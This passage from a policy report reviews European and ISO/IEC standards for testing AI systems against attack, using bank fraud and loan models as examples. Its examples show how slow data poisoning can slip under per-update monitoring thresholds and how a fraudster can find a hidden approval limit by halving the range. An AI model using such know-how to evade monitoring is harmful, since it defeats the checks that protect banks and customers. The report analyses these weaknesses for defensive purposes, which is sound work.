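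The test must include enough payments to show whether the filter meets the limit. If the limit is 90% and the filter blocks 92 of 100 altered fraudulent payments, the measured rate is above the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so the true rate could easily be below it. If the filter blocks 9,200 of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 91.5% and 92.5%.

### Watching precision and recall for signs of attack

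Bezombes and colleagues also suggest using metrics after release. Users who know a system's normal precision and recall can treat unusual values as a possible sign of an attack.

Suppose 1,000 fraudulent payments reach a bank every day and its filter has a recall of 95%. On average it catches 950. If it catches or misses each payment independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 6.9

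The bank sets an alarm for any day when the count falls more than three standard deviations, or about 21, below 950. Without an attack, this alarm goes off less than once a year. Now suppose some of the 1,000 frauds are evasion attacks that always succeed.

| Successful evasions in a day | Expected number of frauds caught | Drop, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 0 | 0.2% |
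| 10 | 940.5 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 100 | 855 | 13.8 | Almost 100% |

Ten evasions lower the count by only 9.5, so they will probably pass unnoticed. The bank is more likely to notice them if it adds up the counts from several days. If the ten evasions happen every day, the expected shortfall after five days is 47.5, just over three standard deviations of the five-day total. After ten days it is more than four. Adding up days does not help against a gang that steals on one day and then stops.

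The calculation also overstates how well the method works, because it assumes exactly 1,000 frauds a day. If the number varies randomly around 1,000, the standard deviation of the daily catch rises to about 31, and the alarm has to be set to go off at a drop of about 92. A hundred evasions would then trigger it only about half the time. Real frauds tend to come in clusters, which makes the count vary even more.

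The bank could remove this noise by calculating recall itself, the share of all frauds caught. But that requires true labels for the frauds it missed, including the successful evasions. Many of those labels arrive only when cardholders complain, perhaps weeks later. Checking approved payments at random would find very few of the missed frauds. If the bank handles a million payments a day and misses 50 frauds, staff who investigate 1,000 approved payments a day will find about one missed fraud every 20 days.

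Precision is quicker to measure, since staff can call the owners of blocked cards, but evasion hardly affects it. If the filter blocks 950 honest payments and 950 frauds, its precision is 50%. Ten evasions reduce that to 49.7%, and a hundred reduce it to 47.2%. Precision is a better warning of poisoning that makes the filter block honest customers.

Bezombes and colleagues acknowledge that this is a general check that works better against massive attacks than specific ones. It takes few resources and is worth running, but a standard that accepted it as the main way to detect evasion would leave nearly all small attacks undetected.

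### What the testing documents specify

Several documents help a tester choose a method, but none of those already published clearly sets a pass mark for resistance to attack.

| Document | What it offers a tester | Who sets the pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measures and statistical tests for classifiers | The user | Published 2022, replacement in draft |
| ETSI TR 104 066 and TR 103 910 | Methods for testing AI security and machine-learning systems | The user | Published 2024 and 2025 |
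| ETSI EN 304 223 | A duty to test before release and deployment | Developers and operators | Published December 2025 |
| ETSI TS 104 216 | A way to assess conformance with EN 304 223 | Still open | In development in January 2026 |
| prEN 18282, clause 11 | Requirements for testing against AI-specific attacks | Probably the provider | Draft, May 2026 |

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) covers models that sort things into classes, such as honest and fraudulent payments. It addresses precision and recall, the quality of the true labels, and ways to keep test data from leaking into training. ISO/IEC warns that accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, as honest payments are at the bank.

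The specification also includes statistical tests that show whether a difference is likely to be more than chance. One is the McNemar test, which compares two models on the same data by looking only at the cases where they disagree. Suppose the bank runs its old and new filters on 1,000 known frauds. The old filter alone catches 30 of them, and the new filter alone catches 15. The test statistic is

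(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the new filter is probably worse. The test can't identify the cause, which could be poisoned data, a programming error or an unlucky choice of settings.

TS 4213 also has measures of response time, throughput and energy use. ISO/IEC groups them under computational complexity, but an operator could use them to look for inputs designed to exhaust a model's computing resources. The specification's main clauses cover test conditions, measures, statistical tests and reporting. None is devoted to attackers or minimum performance.

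Its replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), will apply to more kinds of model and will be a full International Standard instead of a technical specification. It was registered as a draft on 29 May 2026, and ISO/IEC lists it as being in the enquiry phase. Its subject is still performance, so a maker will need another document to cover attacks.

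ISO/IEC also has a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Part 2 gives an overview, and Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. An earlier ISO/IEC report, TR 29119-11 (2020), gives guidelines on testing AI-based systems. General documents like these can help a tester plan and record an attack, but they are less suited to setting a single failure rate for a bank, a hospital and an airport.

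ETSI has published two technical reports on testing AI systems. *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) is free and 32 pages long. *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (TR 103 910, 2025) covers testing more broadly. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, TR 103 910 provides metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security, and recommends methods such as risk-based testing, which concentrates on the failures that matter most. Both are reports rather than requirements, so they can't score above 2.

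In a 2022 white paper, ETSI listed "metrics, benchmarks and thresholds (if applicable)" among what is needed to establish trust in an AI system. EN 304 223 still has no thresholds. ETSI requires developers to make sure that every model and system they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process" (provision 5.2.5-1), but doesn't require the model to pass. Operators must test again before deployment, with the developer's support (5.2.5-2). ETSI only recommends that developers share their findings (5.2.5-3), so an operator may repeat the developer's tests and miss the same weakness.

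ETSI TS 104 216 could make these duties more exact, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. ETSI already has a similar specification, TS 103 701, for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and door locks. It gives testers a method for checking devices against ETSI's baseline standard, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. The German Federal Office for Information Security says the specification makes test results comparable.

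That is an encouraging precedent, although the devices were easier to test. The baseline standard addresses easily guessed passwords, for example, and a tester can check whether every camera leaves the factory with the same one. A fraud filter's ability to "withstand" adversarial attacks is a matter of degree. Unless TS 104 216 specifies the attacks and a limit, two assessors could follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions. Use of the specification is also optional, so a maker could ignore any limit it contains.

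### Clause 11 of the draft European standard

The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), has the most complete list of security tests, including tests of resistance to poisoning and red-team testing. Its composite tests presumably combine attacks, which makes sense because a fraudster may first copy a filter and then use the copy to work out how to evade the original.

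One subclause deals with assumptions about what the attacker knows, which can decide the result of a test. Suppose a maker tests its fraud filter against an outsider who can send 100 payments and sees only "block" or "allow". It may find that 2% of altered fraudulent payments get through. Another maker tests an equally good filter against an attacker who has stolen the weights, and 60% get through. The second maker has a worse figure to report because its test was more demanding. A buyer can compare the two filters only if both makers used the same assumptions.

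The "objective criteria" that CEN-CENELEC promises may include numerical limits, but the structure of the draft suggests that the provider has to set them:

- **Length.** The subclause on acceptance criteria starts on page 39. So do the two subclauses before it and the next main clause, on documentation. This leaves only a fraction of a page, which is very little for separate limits on poisoning, evasion and leaks in every kind of high-risk system.
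- **References.** The draft has no normative references, so it doesn't make test methods or limits from another standard part of its own requirements.
- **Approach.** Providers determine the circumstances and risks of their own system. The draft aims at "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" and offers no guarantee against every attack.

The criteria could still be objective without a number. For example, the draft could require a provider to set its limit before the test, explain it, and record the result even if the system fails. That would stop the provider from choosing a limit after the test that the system already meets. An assessor could check this procedure, but results from different providers would still not be comparable, so the draft would get grade 3, not 4. ISO/IEC 24029-3, the draft on statistical tests of robustness, similarly leaves thresholds to companies. It went to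 a vote in February 2026, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

There is good reason not to set the same numerical limit for all high-risk systems in a standard. A missed tumour and a wrongly graded exam don't do the same harm, and attackers may have much more to gain from one system than from another. Bezombes and colleagues wanted requirements to follow from an analysis of the particular system and, where needed, from standards for its sector. But a provider that sets its own limit has an interest in making it lenient. Until sector standards exist, an assessor who thinks the limit is too low can cite little beyond professional judgment.

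Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. prEN 18282 has a subclause on these instructions. If providers state the attack used and the assumptions made along with the result, buyers can at least see how demanding the test was.

A maker may also have to satisfy two standards on the same attack. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists prEN 18229-2, another draft for Article 15, as covering performance metrics, testing frameworks and adversarial resilience. Further drafts cover evaluating language and computer-vision systems. Bezombes and colleagues had warned that cybersecurity and AI committees might write separate standards for the same property, which could be inconsistent. If one standard measures the share of altered inputs that fool the system and another measures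 the smallest alteration that does so, the maker has to run both tests and explain any disagreement between the results.

Assessors also need to check test results, not only whether a test took place. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the Act's requirements to verification methods. For robustness, these include stress tests, checks for data drift, red teaming and chaos engineering (causing failures on purpose to see how a system copes). Under many of the instructions, the assessor establishes whether somebody has carried out the test or put a mechanism in place. If these instructions are taken literally, a filter could satisfy them despite failing every test, as long as its maker had run the tests.

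### Systems that keep learning

Test results apply to the version tested. If the bank retrains its filter every night, it has 365 versions after a year, and the first version's test results become less and less relevant to the latest. For this reason, ENISA concluded that high-risk systems of this kind would need continuous validation and certification.

The bank has to choose which earlier version to compare each new version with. Suppose it rejects any weekly update that lowers recall by more than 0.5 percentage points from the week before. If an attacker poisons the data slowly enough that each update lowers recall by only 0.4 points, every update will pass, and recall will have fallen by 8 points after 20 weeks. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline.

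Choosing test data is just as difficult. Recent payments may include some that the attacker supplied with false labels. The attacker can't influence a protected set of old frauds, but that set goes out of date as fraudsters change their methods. The bank needs to test each version on both sets, and a sudden difference between the two results is worth investigating.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, 365 harmless updates would cause about 18 a year. TS 4213 includes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A nightly test would then flag a change only if it were significant at about the 0.014% level, which requires a McNemar statistic above about 14.5. The filter that lost 30 frauds and gained 15 would pass, because its statistic is 5.0. The correction therefore reduces false alarms but lets more real declines go unnoticed,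 unless the bank uses a larger test set.

ETSI now has a method for continuous assessment. ETSI (2026) announced it in January 2026 with the argument that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. In TS 104 008, ETSI sets out a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The organisation identifies the standards, laws and internal policies that apply to the system.
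2. It turns them into measurable requirements, each with a metric.
3. Software collects evidence and compares the measurements with thresholds set in advance.
4. The results update the system's conformity status, which can lead to a certificate being issued or revoked.

ETSI's process can support a self-assessment, an assessment by an outside party, or certification. One of its two worked examples monitors whether an assistant for customer-support tickets leaks personal data, and the other looks for changes in the data behind a demand forecast. The process is an advance on ENISA's 2023 description, because companies now have a published procedure to follow. ETSI explains how to derive metrics and thresholds, but it doesn't set a minimum recall for every fraud filter. Automation also doesn't produce missing labels, so if cardholders take three weeks to report a fraud, recall will be three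 weeks out of date even on a dashboard that updates every minute.

EN 304 223 is weaker on retesting. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again (5.4.1-2). It doesn't define "major", so a developer could call each of 365 small updates minor. prEN 18282 has a subclause on life-cycle triggers, which presumably lists the events that call for new tests. A trigger based on how much the model's behaviour has changed would be harder to avoid than one based on the size of a single update.

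Under the AI Act, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment. To make continuous learning workable, Article 43 doesn't count changes as substantial if the provider defined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The bank's definition might be "the filter retrains nightly, and recall on the protected test set stays above 93%". A description such as "the filter adapts to new fraud patterns" would permit almost anything, while a more precise one makes it easier to tell when the system has gone beyond the permitted changes.

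Bezombes and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often a system must retrain to count as continuously learning. A requirement limited to "continuously learning systems" might cover systems updated nightly but miss those updated monthly, although an attacker can poison the updates of either.

### The competence of assessors

A good test run by a weak tester can be worse than no test, because it gives people a reason to trust a vulnerable system. Suppose a standard allows at most 60% of attacks to succeed. The same fraud filter would pass at a laboratory whose simple attack succeeds half the time, but fail at one whose better attack succeeds 70% of the time. Makers who know this have a reason to choose the first laboratory. Bezombes and colleagues warned of this kind of problem, writing that assessors without the right competence could "make bad assessments and even bias the market".

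In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately covered cybersecurity and the competence of those who audit, test and certify AI. They said the gap concerned both people who assess AI systems and people who audit a company's management of AI. ISO/IEC was already preparing a project on auditing management, but Bezombes and colleagues were unsure that it would be enough.

That project became ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and adds to the general rules for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1. A bank that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can now ask whether the certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006.

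ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 covers bodies that certify information security management systems under ISO/IEC 27001. Auditing an AI management system requires knowledge of AI, but the resulting certificate isn't evidence that the auditor can prepare an evasion attack or find a back door. The bank could therefore hold both certificates, each from a properly qualified auditor, even if nobody had tested its filter by attacking it.

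The other kinds of assessor also have general standards, ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a technical report CEN-CENELEC published in December 2024, reviews methods and tools for assessing AI. It also discusses the role of testing and metrics, and how to accredit AI certification bodies under ISO/IEC 17065. This is useful preparation, but a technical report can't require an accreditation body to check whether a laboratory knows how to test for data poisoning.

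Laboratories in other fields often show their competence by examining the same sample and comparing results. This method would also suit AI security. An organiser could send each laboratory the same set of models, some with planted back doors, and count how many back doors each one finds. The organiser could also identify laboratories that report back doors where there are none.

EN 304 223 has one provision on assessors' competence, which recommends independent security testers "with technical skills relevant to their AI systems" (5.2.5-2.1). The provision is grade 2, and ETSI doesn't list the skills. A company can instead use its own staff, who know the model well but may be reluctant to delay its release.

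Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies, the outside assessors that national authorities designate, to have staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include cybersecurity, under Article 15, so the staff must know about it. The Act doesn't specify how authorities should check this knowledge, so one might accept a degree in computer science while another asks applicants to demonstrate an attack.

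Skill matters especially because a notified body may have to do more than read documents. Under Annex VII, it can ask the provider for further tests and must carry out adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting other reasonable means. An assessor therefore has to recognise a weak test from the documentation, before having the model to confirm it.

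Article 43 lets providers assess their own high-risk systems, without a notified body, for most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment. Biometric systems are the main exception, though their providers may also be able to choose self-assessment if they apply harmonised standards in full. A competence standard limited to notified bodies would therefore not cover most of the people who assess Annex III systems.

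Where harmonised standards are missing or incomplete, more makers need an outside assessor, and that assessor has fewer agreed tests to apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an analysis by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that the AI Act's inclusion of fundamental rights also presents new challenges for assessment bodies. For example, a body that has spent decades testing medical devices may have to recruit specialists in both discrimination and adversarial attacks.

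Governments have begun to work on assessors' qualifications but have not yet filled this gap. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models. These models fall under a separate part of the Act, and a skilled evaluator of a large language model may know little about tumour scans. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses how government could support a high-quality market for outside assessment. It is a policy paper and doesn't give buyers a standard for checking an assessor.

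## Robustness, oversight, transparency and the other trustworthiness characteristics

People often discover an attack on a machine-learning system through means that weren't designed for security, such as a data-quality check, a log, or an employee who finds a decision odd. This is one reason Bezombes and colleagues also consider cybersecurity in the broad sense, which includes trustworthiness characteristics. They argue that these characteristics both support security and depend on it. A log, for example, is little use if an attacker can edit it.

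### How the characteristics support security

The ENISA survey has a table showing where cybersecurity matters in eight requirements of the draft AI Act. Three of them (risk management, quality management and conformity assessment) concern how a company organises and checks its work. The other five relate more directly to attacks. Suppose the bank also uses a model to score loan applications, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk.

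Data governance, listed first in the table, can help security. The loan model learns from past loans, about 4% of which end in default, so the bank would expect about 80 defaults among 2,000 loans from one broker. If the records show only ten, an ordinary quality check should flag them, whether the broker falsified the records or forgot to update them. Security also helps data quality. Bezombes and colleagues suggest limiting access to the data and using tools that verify where they came from and that nobody has altered them.

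Logs can reveal patterns that no single application shows, such as a series of applications from one device with steadily rising incomes. But logs also contain the incomes, debts and addresses of honest applicants, which a thief could copy without attacking the model. Bezombes and colleagues therefore want companies to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of logs, and to employ people to read them.

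On transparency, the survey treats documentation as a useful control but not as a security requirement in itself. ENISA's Advisory Group, whose opinions are not the agency's official position, went further in June 2025. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), it warned that a company may struggle to investigate an attack on a system whose decisions it can't explain. For example, if the loan model suddenly approves people it would have refused a month ago, and staff can see that one employer's name now adds a lot to the score, they know where to look for poisoned data. The group wanted all AI systems to be explainable, which is ambitious because explanations of large models are often only approximate.

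Human oversight can catch what automated checks miss. For example, a loan officer may notice that ten applicants in a week have the same new employer. Bezombes and colleagues want oversight to be part of the system's design, with mandatory checks and rules for when to involve somebody more senior. Oversight works badly if the officer accepts whatever the model recommends, which the AI Act calls automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists awareness of this bias among the key requirements of the Act's article on oversight, along with the ability to override an output or stop the system. An attacker who takes over a loan officer's account could use the override to approve loans that the model refused.

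Robustness covers accidents as well as attacks. A blurred scan of a payslip can make the model misread an income, and so can a scan whose pixels an attacker has altered. A model that copes with the blurred scan may still fail on the altered one, because the attacker designed it to mislead the model. The survey describes cybersecurity as one aspect of robustness, which includes recovering from attacks as well as resisting them.

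### When the characteristics conflict

Bezombes and colleagues mention only briefly that transparency and cybersecurity might conflict. Shortly after the survey appeared, ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, raised a related problem when he called for "the right balance between security and system performance", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*.

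The loan model shows how transparency can help an attacker. Suppose the bank refuses an application and explains that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €2,450 a month. This explanation is useful to an honest applicant, but a fraudster could use it to forge a payslip showing the required income.

Keeping the figure secret offers limited protection. A fraudster who knows that the limit is between €1,000 and €5,000 can find it to within €50 in seven applications by halving the range each time. The bank would gain more from checking payslips with employers and limiting repeat applications than from giving vague reasons.

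The instructions for a high-risk system raise a similar problem, because they have to state any known circumstances that may affect its expected level of cybersecurity. For example, a warning that the model often misses altered payslips in low-resolution scans would help a bank, but it would also help a forger.

A standard could settle the conflict by specifying who gets which information:

| Reader | What the reader needs | What the provider or bank may withhold |
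|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | The main reasons, and how to contest the decision | Details of the fraud checks |
| Bank that uses the model | Test results, assumptions about the attacker, known weaknesses | Inputs that would carry out an attack |
| Assessor | Everything relevant to the assessment, including those inputs | Nothing relevant |

Such a rule would also need a limit, or companies could hide anything embarrassing. The standard could require them to explain to the assessor how each withheld detail would help an attacker.

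EU law already uses selective disclosure in one situation. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted technical access. These duties don't require the provider to publish the information, and they don't apply if the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

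The Omnibus also addresses a conflict between fairness and confidentiality. To find out whether its loan model discriminates by ethnicity, the bank may need data on ethnicity, which it would otherwise be safer not to hold. A provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

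This is a good model for a standard because it states when one goal may give way to another and on what conditions. But once the bank has deleted the data, it can't repeat the same check after retraining. The ban on access by other parties, taken literally, could also prevent an outside assessor from repeating the bank's test.

### Two committees and a growing number of drafts

When the ENISA survey appeared, CEN-CENELEC's security committee, JTC 13, dealt with cybersecurity in the narrow sense, and its AI committee, JTC 21, dealt with the trustworthiness characteristics. Bezombes and colleagues warned that this division could produce duplicate standards, which they considered inefficient and even counterproductive. They recommended formal links between the committees.

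Specialists in fundamental rights and in security could disagree about how long to keep logs. Discrimination in lending may take years to discover, so fundamental rights specialists have reason to want long retention. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft logging standard prEN 18229-1, requires providers whose systems could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause. Security specialists would rather delete sensitive data early. If a lender logs 3,000 loan applications a day, a thief could take about 5.5 million records from five years of logs, compared with 270,000 from 90 days.

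A single standard could reconcile the two, for example by requiring the bank to replace names with codes after 90 days and store the key elsewhere. The draft defines de-identification, but its subclause on log protection and privacy takes up less than a page. Other parts of the draft are useful for security. The events it describes include changes in security status, data integrity and the use of computing resources, and the last could help reveal an attack that exhausts a model.

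For cybersecurity, CEN and CENELEC followed ENISA's advice. WG 5, a joint working group within JTC 21, drafted prEN 18282. WG 4 is responsible for logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness, so the two groups still have to coordinate where those subjects involve attacks. ENISA hadn't fully worked out how trustworthiness relates to the security goals by January 2025, when its slides *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025) listed that relationship among the challenges for certifying AI.

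The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop standards jointly with ISO/IEC on two central subjects, risk management and trustworthiness, because of "the specificities of the European context". It had a good reason, since the AI Act protects people, while ISO 31000, ISO's general risk standard, is designed for organisations pursuing their own objectives. But a company that sells worldwide may now have to follow two methods.

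The European trustworthiness standard was originally meant to unify the more detailed standards, including the one on cybersecurity. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes it as an "entry point" to them. It has since become a series of five parts, each covering a subject on which the Commission requested standards. CEN-CENELEC can now publish each part when it is finished, but the unified approach ENISA hoped for is harder to achieve.

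The split has also caused confusion. Part 2 used to cover accuracy and robustness, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists it as covering transparency. *AI Agents Under EU Law* still describes the old scope. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* combines the old title with the new description, and gives January 2027 as the expected date for a draft. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is meant to help companies until harmonised standards are available, but it refers them to the old Part 2.

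Accuracy and robustness are now Parts 4 and 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish prEN 18282 in January 2027, so its rules on adversarial testing may be final before WG 4 has a full draft on robustness. That order could work well if WG 4 refers to those tests instead of writing its own.

### What can fall between the drafts

Providers use CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 to identify AI-specific threats and risks, which they then consider in their overall risk management rather than in a separate system. The draft standard for overall risk management is prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

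The draft standard prEN 18228 is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", but a note in another draft, prEN 18282, describes cybersecurity risk as the potential for threats to "cause harm to an organization". If an attacker can find out who was in a hospital's training data, an analyst who follows the note might count the hospital's fines and lost reputation, while the risk management process needs information about the harm to patients. The introduction to prEN 18282 mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the committee could fix the inconsistency by changing the note.

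A definition in prEN 18228, which the logging draft repeats with a note, could exclude some attacks. Under that note, threats to an AI system are hazards "only if they are themselves a source of harm". For example, copying the weights of a face-recognition system that looks for wanted people at an airport injures nobody, but somebody could later use the stolen copy to design glasses that fool the system and let a dangerous person through.

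prEN 18282 leaves this kind of theft to conventional security standards, and under prEN 18228 the provider might not count it as a hazard. A careful analyst could still include it as a step in a "risk scenario", the draft's term for part of the path from hazard to harm, but the note doesn't encourage this.

prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels. prEN 18282 probably leaves the pass marks for security tests to providers too. The same company could therefore decide how much risk is acceptable and how well its system has to resist attack.

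The references between the drafts also need correcting. prEN 18228 incorporates Part 1 of the trustworthiness series into its own requirements, but cites it under its former title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Part 1 now covers only logging, so a provider who follows the reference won't find the requirements on transparency and human oversight.

### AI products under the Cyber Resilience Act

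The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. As adopted in 2024, it applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's cybersecurity duty takes effect for the uses listed in Annex III. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

A program that ranks job applicants can come under both laws. Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act treats such a product as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

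1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
2. The maker's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that law's requirements.
3. The declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The Omnibus added a reference to this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026), the new provision has applied since 2 August 2026.

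The rule works in only one direction:

| Requirement | Does compliance with the other law count? | Supporting standards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: cybersecurity | Yes, under the three conditions | prEN 18282 for AI-specific attacks |
| AI Act: accuracy and robustness | No | Parts 4 and 5 of prEN 18229 |
| AI Act: logging, transparency and oversight | No | Parts 1 to 3 of prEN 18229 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: product security and vulnerability handling | No | The EN 40000 series and standards for particular products |

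JTC 13 is responsible for the EN 40000 series, which covers products in general. A manufacturer that follows only that series may have secure updates and good password protection but no defence against poisoned training data. It would then struggle to meet the third condition, so it will probably need prEN 18282 as well.

The Cyber Resilience Act is stronger on availability than the AI Act. Its essential requirements include protecting a product's important functions against denial-of-service attacks, which the AI Act's list of attacks omits. The maker of the recruitment program therefore has a legal reason to consider inputs that exhaust the model's computing resources, even if prEN 18282 doesn't mention them.

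This doesn't help with every high-risk system. The AI Act applies to a bank that builds a loan model for its own use, but the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't, because the bank isn't selling a product. The bank has other security duties under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own legislation, so a maker of software that detects tumours can't use Article 12 and has to show compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in another way.

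In their June 2025 paper, Beltrán Pardo and colleagues proposed a grid showing how common aspects of AI security fit the requirements of EU laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, the GDPR and NIS2, the directive on the security of important services. With a grid like this, the bank could see which duties overlap and which it has to meet separately. They also asked ENISA to provide minimum security baselines with measurable criteria for different kinds of AI system.

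The Omnibus tells the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with several laws at once. However, the request covers only the AI Act and the product laws listed in that Act's Annex I, which doesn't include the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Which standards cover which characteristic

Some European documents adopt international texts, while others are separate projects on the same subject. CEN-CENELEC plans to adopt ISO/IEC 5259-2, on measuring data quality, without changes. It has its own draft on human oversight, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) opened for German comments until 7 October 2026. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is draft guidance, so its coverage grade could be at most 2.

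| Characteristic | European document | Status in December 2026 | Related ISO/IEC document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, May 2026 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Data quality | prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Draft, November 2024 | ISO/IEC 5259-2 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development | ISO/IEC TR 24027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; publication listed for May 2027 | ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft expected January 2027 | ISO/IEC 12792 |
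| Explainability | No separate part | – | ISO/IEC TS 6254 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, August 2026 | ISO/IEC DIS 42105 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began August 2026 | ISO/IEC TS 4213 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project began August 2026 | ISO/IEC 24029 series |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; publication listed for January 2027 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
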